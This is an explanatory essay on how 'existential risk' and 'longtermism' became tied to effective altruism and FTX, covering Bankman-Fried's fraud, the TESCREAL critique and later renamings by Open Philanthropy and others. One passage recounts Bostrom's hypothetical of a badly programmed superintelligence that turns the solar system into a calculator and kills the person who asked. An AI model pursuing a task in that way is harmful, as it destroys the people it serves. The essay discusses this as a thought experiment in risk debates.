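# Effective Altruism, FTX and the Reputation of "Existential Risk" and "Longtermism"

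## How the vocabulary of AI risk became tied to effective altruism and FTX

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity or permanently cripple it took much of their vocabulary from effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others and act on them. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading donor to EA until FTX collapsed in November 2022. He is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

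Since FTX collapsed, people who work on AI risk have disagreed about whether using phrases such as "existential risk" and "longtermism" does them more harm than good. The worry comes partly from the fraud and partly from hostility to the ideas themselves. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group these ideas under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

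### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a danger threatens one person, a local group, or all of humankind. Intensity is whether the victims can recover from the harm or cope with it, which makes it "endurable", or are killed or permanently crippled, which makes it "terminal". A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

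The second half of that definition includes disasters that leave survivors, which makes existential risk broader than extinction risk, the risk that all humans die. A virus engineered to spread silently and then kill everyone is an extinction risk. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian state that never falls. Such a state could leave billions of people alive, but it would still be an existential catastrophe because humanity would never recover the future it had lost. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the broadest term and covers any risk of harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe, but Bostrom did not count it as an existential risk because he thought humanity could eventually recover.

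Replacing "existential" with "extinction" narrows a claim, and replacing it with "global catastrophic" widens it, though in conversation people often treat the words as equivalents. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that writers used "existential risk" to mean only extinction more often than they used it in Bostrom's sense. Even the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, used it that way on its website.

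Unlike the everyday sense, Bostrom's original sense also covers futures in which human life goes on but humankind permanently loses its potential to develop into "posthumanity", a condition beyond the present human one. He called these futures "crunches", one of his four kinds of existential disaster. Taken literally, this seems to count a peaceful civilization as a disaster if it could never become anything other than human, and many people who dread extinction would disagree.

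AI was part of the concept of existential risk from the start. Twenty years before FTX failed, Bostrom published a list of ways intelligent life could suddenly go extinct, ranked roughly by likelihood. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and someone turns it off. He imagined a machine that, given a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked.

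### The argument for longtermism

The word "longtermism" is younger. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, Oxford philosophers who had helped to found effective altruism, coined it around 2017, and MacAskill brought it to a general readership with his book *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022. The basic argument has three premises:

1. Future people matter morally just as much as people alive today.
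2. There may be far more of them than there are people now, or than there have ever been.
3. People today can do something to make those future lives go better.

If all three hold, then improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill deliberately wrote "a" key priority, which leaves room for others, such as relieving poverty now. Strong longtermism leaves little room for them. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended the view that the most important feature of our present actions is their effect on the far future. Elliott Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to their paper, distinguishes an axiological version, about the value of actions, from a deontic version, about what people ought to do. A parent could accept that the far future contains most of the value at stake and still deny any duty to put it ahead of her own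 children.

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy, since most of what anyone does today will have no traceable effect in a thousand years. Extinction is the obvious exception. It is permanent, so preventing it has consequences for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted. This is how an abstract claim about future people turns into a reason to work on pandemics or AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten trillion people could live in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten million lives in expectation:

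$$10^{13} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{7}$$

In a 2013 article, Bostrom made the general point that on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. He drew from this a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

Philosophers have disputed every step of this argument. Andreas Mogensen has argued that people may give somewhat less weight to each later generation, much as ordinary morality lets them favor close kin over strangers. The number of future people counts in full only if adding happy people to the world makes it better, and many do not think it does. Others doubt that anyone can foresee the distant effects of an action well enough to act on them, a problem that Greaves and MacAskill discuss as "cluelessness". People also worry about multiplying the size of the future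 by the chance of saving it, because if the future is big enough, even a minuscule chance can outweigh any certain good in the present.

Some longtermists reply that the probabilities are far from minuscule and fall in the range for which people already wear seat belts. Longtermists also point out that much of the work, such as vaccine research, helps people alive now. They do not always notice how far this second reply goes for AI. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone within a few decades has enough reason to worry for the sake of people alive today, whatever they think about the distant future.

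### How the terms reached work on AI

Effective altruists at first focused mostly on cheap medical interventions, such as insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. Many later moved toward preventing pandemics, nuclear war and disasters from AI. Much of the intellectual case for that move came from Oxford, where Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, partly to study existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill published their paper through Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. MacAskill also helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that promotes the movement.

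Funding spread the vocabulary further. Among funders linked to effective altruism, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) is the largest supporter of work on AI risk. It draws on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Researchers who wanted to study the dangers of AI in the 2010s had few funders of that size to apply to. The staff who read the applications thought in terms of existential risk and the long-term future, so it would have been odd for applicants to use different language.

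Bankman-Fried had ties to the movement before he made his fortune. According to *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, a *New York Times* report carried by India's Deccan Herald, he told MacAskill over lunch as an undergraduate that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by making a lot of money and giving most of it away. Effective altruists call this "earning to give", and Bankman-Fried often told journalists that it was why he had gone into finance.

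In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, a grant program for longtermist projects. Its staff planned to give at least $100 million in the first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By mid-2022 they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for work on AI and totaled about $20 million, while about $34 million went to building the effective altruism movement itself. The two largest grants on the fund's website were $15 million to Longview, a philanthropic group, and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill advised both Longview and the Future Fund and sat on the Centre's board.

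The usual figure for the fund's total is $160 million. Jeremy Kahn's *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022) reported that the fund itself claimed to have awarded that sum by 1 September 2022, but Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) described it as commitments, which may not all have been paid. In October the FTX Foundation said $90 million had gone through the Future Fund, and the *Times* could not establish how much of that had reached anyone. Some pledges never became grants. Kahn lists $7.5 million for the statistics site Our World in Data, whose board turned the money down after its own checks.

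### The collapse of FTX

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* had been in bookshops for about three months when FTX failed. He was then the best-known advocate of longtermism and an adviser to Bankman-Fried's fund. He had also texted Elon Musk to try to interest him in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried, and the messages became public during Twitter's lawsuit against Musk.

Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's five-person team resigned on 10 November 2022. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded it, and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. MacAskill, who also signed the statement, wrote on Twitter the next day that ideas he had spent his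 career promoting were the source of some of the goodwill toward Bankman-Fried, and added, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon the same week, so he was still in the news nearly four years after FTX collapsed.

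How much the movement's leaders should have known is disputed. Kerry Vaughan, a former Centre for Effective Altruism employee who had broken with the movement, wrote in the discussion under the resignation letter that many staff had left Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, after a conflict in its first months. He believed that accounts of Bankman-Fried's conduct there had circulated widely among EA leaders, but he did not claim that they knew of any fraud at FTX. One person who had left Alameda at the time called his summary inaccurate, while another thought one of the contested points was overstated "but not fundamentally inaccurate".

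### Disliking the idea and disliking the company it keeps

A word can become a liability because listeners dislike what it means. Someone may understand the argument for longtermism and find it repellent to weigh trillions of hypothetical people against people alive today. Someone else may read about "posthumanity" in Bostrom's paper and want no part of it. Both object to the ideas themselves, so a synonym will not win them over unless it hides what the speaker believes.

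Listeners may instead dislike the people who use the word. This is stigma by association, in which a claim loses standing because of its links to discredited people or groups, not because of its content. Bankman-Fried's thefts have no bearing on whether a badly designed machine could kill everyone, or on how well bed nets stop mosquitoes. Yet Devex's *What will FTX’s collapse mean for global health and development* said that he had damaged the reputation of effective altruism, and raised concerns about causes far removed from cryptocurrency, such as animal welfare and global health.

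A word can acquire this kind of stigma only if listeners recognize which group uses it. Some already did in 2022. In the same discussion under the resignation letter, one commenter criticized an effective altruist who had asked a professor for his opinion on "existential threats", and called the question "a strongly EA-identifying approach".

The two kinds of dislike can also reinforce each other. Moskovitz wrote after the collapse that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behavior or given him a convenient rationalization for it, and that "Either is bad." Someone who agrees with him treats the fraud as evidence about the ideas, because a philosophy of maximizing good is flawed if it makes theft easy to excuse. MacAskill replied to such criticism that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and he cited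 earlier passages in which he and Ord had warned against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. Kahn observed that they had based those warnings partly on the utilitarian argument that bad publicity would hurt the larger cause, and a critic could fairly answer that a rule against fraud needs a stronger justification.

An experimenter could in principle separate stigma by association from dislike of the content. Changing the term while keeping the claim the same would show the effect of the wording, and changing the speaker while keeping the term would show the effect of who uses it. A new name can help against stigma by association, at least until listeners learn who adopted it, while dislike of the content calls for a better argument or a different claim.

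The answer may also depend on the audience. Members of the public may know Bankman-Fried as a cryptocurrency swindler but never have heard of longtermism, so the scandal cannot have damaged the term for them. Journalists who covered FTX know who funded whom, and may read "existential risk" as a clue to a source's backers. An official has to consider how opponents could use a meeting or a hire against her, even if she finds the argument convincing. Donors' own reputations are tied to the organizations they support. The effect on recruits could run in either direction, since a student who has read MacAskill may search for jobs using the same terms that would put another student off.

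## The TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

On 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, WIRED published an essay on effective altruism by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused a demand to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company says she resigned, according to TIME.

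Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, complained that reporters were examining the movement's ties to Bankman-Fried but missing its influence on AI research. She described effective altruists as an "overwhelmingly white male group" whose ideology had set off a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. As a contrast, the essay ends with Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization that built language technology to revive te reo Māori and licensed the data so that Māori people benefit from it first. Gebru objected to what the movement wanted from AI, and most of her argument does not depend on FTX's collapse.

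A few months later, Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, was editing a series on eugenics for the website Truthdig. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* records that Torres and Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL" during that work. They set out the full argument in *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024 in a special issue on the ideologies of AI.

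### The argument in First Monday

The acronym's eight letters stand for seven ideologies, since effective altruism supplies two of them. Some are beliefs and others are communities:

| Ideology | Central belief or aim | A prominent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, for instance to live indefinitely | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Humanity should spread into space and become, or create, many kinds of posthuman mind | Max More |
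| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better (the online community, not the school of philosophy) | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to help others as much as they can | William MacAskill |
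| Longtermism | Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority | Toby Ord |

Gebru and Torres first argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of many AI companies, is unsafe because it is "unscoped". Engineers can test a bridge because someone has specified what it must carry and in what conditions. AGI has no such specification, so nobody can test whether it is safe. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Globaia's popular guide to the paper, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, notes that other developers define it differently. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) also highlights the lack of scope when summarizing Gebru and Torres's paper.

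Gebru and Torres argue that so many capable people treat AGI as the obvious goal because of a moral outlook that descends from Anglo-American eugenics. In their account, a small and overlapping set of people carried this outlook through the seven TESCREAL ideologies into the companies and foundations that now pay for AI research, and the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists came with it. They argue that the companies therefore build systems that harm marginalized people and concentrate power, and that they escape accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

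This argument contains three separate claims, about where the ideologies came from, who belongs to them, and what they lead people to do. Someone could accept the third and reject the first.

### Common origin

Transhumanism has the strongest evidence of descent from eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word in 1957, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and reformers tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second arose with genetic engineering and biotechnology. *Talk by Dr. Gebru*, a set of notes on one of her lectures, dates the second wave from the 1990s and describes it as mostly "positive" eugenics, which aims to improve people. Gebru and Torres regard the whole TESCREAL bundle as part of this second wave.

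The term "existential risk", which is central to the field, has its own ties to transhumanism. Bostrom introduced it in a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*, as Ćirković mentions in *Forecast for the Next Eon*. Among the "crunches" in his paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people will have more children and slowly lower the intelligence of the species. He thought other developments would overtake such a slow process, so it mattered little to his argument.

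For this reason Torres objects to "existential risk" more than to "extinction". In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres calls Bostrom's definition far more controversial than the everyday sense of the term, because it is "bound up with" the TESCREAL bundle. Anyone who finds a posthuman future unappealing has no reason to fear losing it, though they may still fear dying.

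The claim that these ideologies share an origin would fail for any that took its main premises from elsewhere, and effective altruism and longtermism took many of theirs from utilitarian philosophy. Peter Singer's ethics inspired effective altruism. Longtermists rely on population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may never begin, which goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Neither influence came through Huxley. It seems fairest to say that longtermism took its moral arithmetic mostly from utilitarians and its ideas about digital minds and settled galaxies from transhumanists.

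Eli Sennesh and James Hughes defended transhumanism itself in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), and called the acronym a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes had founded with Bostrom. Transhumanism has a left-wing tradition too, and someone who wants public hospitals to offer enhancement to everybody has different politics from someone who wants to sell it to the rich. A critic can answer that even with free choice and equal access, if everyone chooses children by the same idea of a better human being, disabled people may still find that society regards their lives as mistakes to avoid.

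A more general reply is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also invented statistical correlation, and his politics don't make correlation coefficients unreliable. By the same reasoning, Huxley's politics don't show that concerns about the dangers of AI are mistaken.

The critics' best answer is that an idea's origin matters when its discredited premise is still in use. *Talk by Dr. Gebru* gives the example of PELTIV, short for "potential expected long-term instrumental value", a metric that she said effective altruists had used to score people partly by IQ. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, also argues that the bundle depends on the early eugenicists' idea of intelligence. This is a fair objection to a movement that ranks its recruits by IQ, and to forecasts that treat intelligence as a single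 quantity that can increase without limit in a machine. It is a much weaker objection to the argument that an AI system could be dangerous because its makers cannot control it, since that argument does not rank some people above others.

### Common membership

Bostrom is the critics' best example of overlap. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and then ran the Oxford institute where much of the longtermist case was developed. The institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The communities also share donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink aims to link brains to computers, recommended MacAskill's book in 2022 as "a close match for my philosophy". Vrye Weekblad (2024), a South African publication,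 repeated Gebru and Torres's finding that the communities overlap significantly.

Biographies of prominent people can show that the groups know and fund one another, but they are weaker evidence of what ordinary members believe. A better test would be to survey a large sample from each community about which of the other six views they hold, and compare their answers with those of similar people outside the communities. If effective altruists were no keener on posthuman minds than other graduates of the same age, the claim would be limited to leaders and donors.

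In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a 2024 article for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan concedes that the acronym picks out real assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share and seldom notice. Brennan compares them to the belief in elections that Republicans and Democrats share, which would stand out to a medieval peasant. But Brennan argues that people can share the premises of a conversation without sharing beliefs. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Peter Singer accepts effective altruism but doubts longtermism.

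Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, objected to being grouped with cosmists, saying, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." He also runs Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that hosts conferences for rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists. The *Guardian* reported in June 2024 that the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy were trying to recover about $5 million that they alleged had helped to secure the property. Habryka could be right about cosmists, but Lighthaven shows that at least rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the last four letters of the acronym, are closely connected.

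Gebru and Torres can answer this objection because they do not claim that everyone involved holds all of these beliefs. Globaia reports their qualification that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper is about what drives the race to AGI. On that reading, it matters little whether a junior grantee has heard of cosmism, because a few funders and founders decide what gets built. The qualification makes the thesis more plausible, but it also rules out a common use of the label, which is to infer what someone believes from where they work.

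### Common consequences

The third claim bears most directly on AI policy. If AGI will bring either paradise or extinction, it matters enormously who builds it first, and a group that thinks itself careful has a reason to hurry. Harm to people along the way looks small by comparison. Gebru and Torres write that the threat of extinction thus serves to justify "attempts to build unscoped systems which are inherently unsafe". *Whose Safety?* similarly observes that fear of an apocalypse has spurred these people to try to develop AGI first.

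Some of the history fits the TESCREAL critique. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic, an AI developer whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. Torres warned in Truthdig that people will "get trampled in the march to paradise". As an example of harm, Torres points to workers in Kenya whom an OpenAI contractor paid as little as $1.32 an hour to sort descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

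The critics need to show that the ideology made a difference. Companies underpay contractors in many industries where it has no influence. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have built systems of the same general kind, and the hope of profit is enough to explain their work. Brennan adds that many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. If the same systems would have arrived at about the same time without these ideologies, then belief in extinction risk did not cause the race and at most provided an excuse for it.

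A second claimed consequence is that long-term AI risk draws attention and money away from other problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) counts $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, and argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable gives it priority over questions such as democratic governance. That is a lot of money for one donor to put behind one view of a technology. But showing that it crowds out other work would require evidence that funders gave less to research on bias or labor conditions as a result. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, might otherwise have spent the money on malaria rather than on that research.

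Torres fears that the prospect of a paradise for trillions of people could lead someone to justify any means, which would be worse than neglect. Brennan replies that these philosophers do discuss horrifying thought experiments, as ethicists generally do, but that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them. Torres mostly documents fundraising, media training and lobbying, which are ordinary activities for any movement. Bankman-Fried's fraud complicates this reply. Brennan calls it the sort of crime that occurs in every large movement and notes that effective altruists universally condemned it, but their condemnation afterward does not show whether the philosophy made it easier for him to begin.

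The critics' advice to give up AGI as a goal does not depend on their genealogy, including the link they draw from Huxley to Bostrom. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives the same advice on grounds of scientific method, arguing that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to say which goals are worth pursuing and why.

### A moral critique without the acronym

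Alice Crary (2023) attacks the same movement with a different argument in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay for the journal *Radical Philosophy*. She treats longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, and effective altruism as an outgrowth of utilitarianism. She brings up eugenics late in the essay, in a passage on enhancement and race, and her argument does not depend on it.

Crary first objects to effective altruists' method of judging well-being from no particular standpoint, which they use to compare a child in Malawi, a caged hen and a person born in ten thousand years. She argues that this detachment makes it impossible to see injustice, because understanding why a group is poor or in danger requires knowing the history of who did what to whom. Some effective altruists answer that they could evaluate protest movements and use qualitative evidence. She replies that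 the detached method would still spoil the result.

Longtermists also claim that humanity is now at a uniquely dangerous point and that an additional happy person makes the world better. Crary thinks that people who reason this way offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against atrocious means. In her view, it is meaningless to ask in the abstract whether more happy people would be a moral gain. She therefore considers the calculations based on that question meaningless too, and doesn't try to correct them.

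That is the most debatable step in the essay. A reader who finds population ethics much too abstract can still understand what it means to ask whether it would be worse for humanity to end next century than to carry on.

Crary's discussion of climate change is more damaging, because it deals with what longtermists have actually written. MacAskill's "best guess" was that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. Crary objects to the comfort he seems to take from this, when such warming could kill billions and the harm already falls mostly on poor and Indigenous people. Brennan, answering a similar complaint from Torres, says that longtermists have more reason than other people to cut emissions, and that the disagreement is about how likely each disaster is. This only partly answers the charge of indifference, because Crary thinks it is already a moral mistake to sort disasters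 by whether anyone survives them.

She calls the suspected fraud at FTX "a sideshow to the main event". Her objection would stand even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, and renaming longtermism would not answer it. But the objection would not refute a warning about AI that rests only on danger to people alive today.

### Stopping AI and speeding it up

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and wants research paused indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that AI will save so many lives that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. According to an essay in The Guardian, effective accelerationists, who share Andreessen's impatience, believe that the second law of thermodynamics makes AGI inevitable. Gebru and Torres apply the TESCREAL label to both camps, which needs some defending because the camps want opposite laws.

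The defense is that the two camps are "two sides of the same coin", a phrase that Jaiswal repeats. Much of the evidence comes from Brennan, who points out that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Gebru has called this shared outlook a "secular religion" that sells both utopia and apocalypse. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that longtermism can either motivate criticism based on existential risk or be used to present AGI as something humanity's long-term future requires.

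The defense also has a causal version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. By Altman's account, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic. But if he was even partly right, warnings about AGI helped start the race to build it, which Yudkowsky now wants to stop.

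The TESCREAL bundle is a poor guide, though, to the policies people want. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on AI legislation than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. Torres has criticized Yudkowsky for favoring a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, and Brennan asks how Torres's own ban would work without a similar threat. Because the acronym groups people by the future they hope for, it is little help in predicting whether they would support a bill, and it can put someone who calls for a halt in the same group as the investors she wants to restrain.

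### The spread of the label

The term "TESCREAL" spread quickly through opinion pages. The *Washington Spectator* and the *Financial Times* both used it in May 2023, almost a year before *First Monday* published the paper. The novelist Charles Stross used it in *Scientific American* that December, and *Charlie Hebdo* explained it to French readers in August 2024. Neşe Devenot extended it well beyond AGI in the *Journal of Psychedelic Studies*, applying it to wealthy promoters of psychedelic medicine.

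The science writer Adam Becker covered much of the same ground for general readers in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which examines longtermists and rationalists alongside Silicon Valley's plans for space. Gil Duran's *The Nerd Reich* followed in 2026. Duran traces a line from obscure philosophers to Peter Thiel, Musk, Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to *“The Nerd Reich” is the book Silicon Valley elites don’t want you to read* (Guerrero 2026). That is a genealogy of the political right, and someone who gives a tenth of her salary to buy bed nets would be surprised to be included in it. Gebru's own book, *The View from Somewhere*, is forthcoming, according to Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru*.

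Most scholars who use the term already share the criticism. *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, treats the bundle as an established account of AI safety's origins and builds on it. Others are wary of it. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service in May 2026 that the idea "is highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". These examples show that the label is well established among critics of the technology industry, but not that voters have heard of it.

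The charge has also begun to shift. Duran (2026) introduced a podcast interview with Gebru that November, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the talk of saving or destroying humanity is a "massive marketing scheme" to seize resources and consolidate power. In 2024 Gebru and Torres had described people who sincerely believed in an ideology. If people are instead promoting claims they don't believe, the accusation is different, and the history of eugenics does little to explain their behavior.

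## What funders and organizations renamed after 2022, and the reasons they gave

While critics were spreading the word "TESCREAL", some of the organizations they criticized were renaming themselves or parts of their work. Between 2023 and 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist portfolio, the team that funded the movement's growth, its AI program and then itself. Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge part of their income, renamed the cause area that covers AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, renamed a fund.

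Most of these changes were relabelings, in which an organization changes a name while most of the work continues.

| Organization | Old name | New name | Date | Stated reason | Did the work change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Longtermism (portfolio) | Global Catastrophic Risks | By September 2023 | The risks also threaten people soon; the name matches "Global Health and Wellbeing" better | Same main causes, but a different question for judging grants |
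| Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | By September 2023 | None on the team's web page | Little; it still funds effective altruism |
| Giving What We Can | Safeguarding the long-term future; also "creating a better future" | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Around 2023 | Fits the causes it now recommends, and donors with different motives | Somewhat; it stopped recommending climate charities |
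| Longview Philanthropy | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | By November 2023 | None on the fund's web pages | Little; the fund is closing in 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Navigating Transformative AI | 15 October 2025 | Covers the program's full scope; corrects the idea that the funder opposes AI | Not at first; it may broaden |
| Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | 18 November 2025 | It now works with many donors | Programs became funds that other donors can join |

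Organizations in this field were changing names before FTX failed, so a name change after November 2022 is weak evidence of embarrassment on its own. On 15 September 2022, eight weeks before the bankruptcy, Giving What We Can announced that its legal entity would become the Effective Ventures Foundation. That entity also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and had shared its name, so the change dropped "altruism" from the legal name while Bankman-Fried was still a celebrated donor.

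### Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio

Open Philanthropy used to sort its causes into "longtermist" and "near-termist" ones. When it promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive in 2021, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced that the near-termist half would become "Global Health and Wellbeing", because he thought "near-termism" gave "the inaccurate impression that this work doesn't value future generations". The other half kept the name "longtermist", which referred to a philosophy rather than a subject.

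Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist half "Global Catastrophic Risks" within a year of FTX's collapse. Berger still wrote of "our Longtermism portfolio" in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, which Open Philanthropy (2023) sent to its newsletter subscribers in May. By 29 September it was advertising jobs on a Global Catastrophic Risks team, which it told applicants was "formerly known as the Longtermism team". Open Philanthropy had already used the phrase "global catastrophic risks" for a group of possible causes when it still published on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of.

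Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* gives two reasons for the change. The main one is that the risks could kill many people in the near future, so they don't matter only in the long term. The other, given in brackets, is that the new name better parallels "Global Health and Wellbeing".

The staff's stated standard for judging grants also changed. In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that they judged a longtermist grant by roughly how much it "raises the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future". Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*, a later version of the same comparison, describes judging a grant by how much it "reduces the chance of a catastrophic event that endangers billions of people".

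These questions can give different answers. A store of seeds and technical manuals from which survivors could rebuild civilization might do a lot for the long-term future, but it wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely. A plan that stops a pandemic from killing two billion people does very well on the newer question, even if humanity would certainly have recovered. Most grants for AI safety or against engineered pathogens would pass both tests, though, and Open Philanthropy softened each question with the words "something like". The focus areas also barely changed. AI, biosecurity and recruiting people to work on them were there in 2021, and the later list adds only forecasting. To find out whether the new question affected spending, someone would have to compare the number of grants that pass only one of the two tests before and after 2023.

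The stated reason doesn't explain the timing. Open Philanthropy could have said in 2021 that AI and pandemics threaten people alive today, but it kept the word "longtermist" for two more years. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. A funder that changed its vocabulary because AI suddenly seemed close would have done so at about the same time as one that wanted to distance itself from Bankman-Fried, so the date doesn't show which motive was responsible.

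There is some evidence for both explanations. The same newsletter of May 2023 announced that Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, was taking three months' leave to work full-time on AI safety standards, which suggests he did not think the danger was centuries away. It also referred, with no apparent reluctance, to policy ideas that could reduce "existential risk from AI". By the following spring, however, Berger was thinking about reputation. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) regretted not having objected to a grant for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that effective altruists bought for conferences. He had failed to see that people could mock it as an "effective altruist castle", and that this would hurt organizations that had nothing to do with the purchase. Someone at Open Philanthropy probably applied the same thinking to the word "longtermism", but Berger's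 comments were about the building and do not show that reputation decided the portfolio's name.

Berger's review also described plans to expand Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, partly because the end of the FTX Future Fund had left a gap. Open Philanthropy was therefore not retreating from the causes it had funded under the old label.

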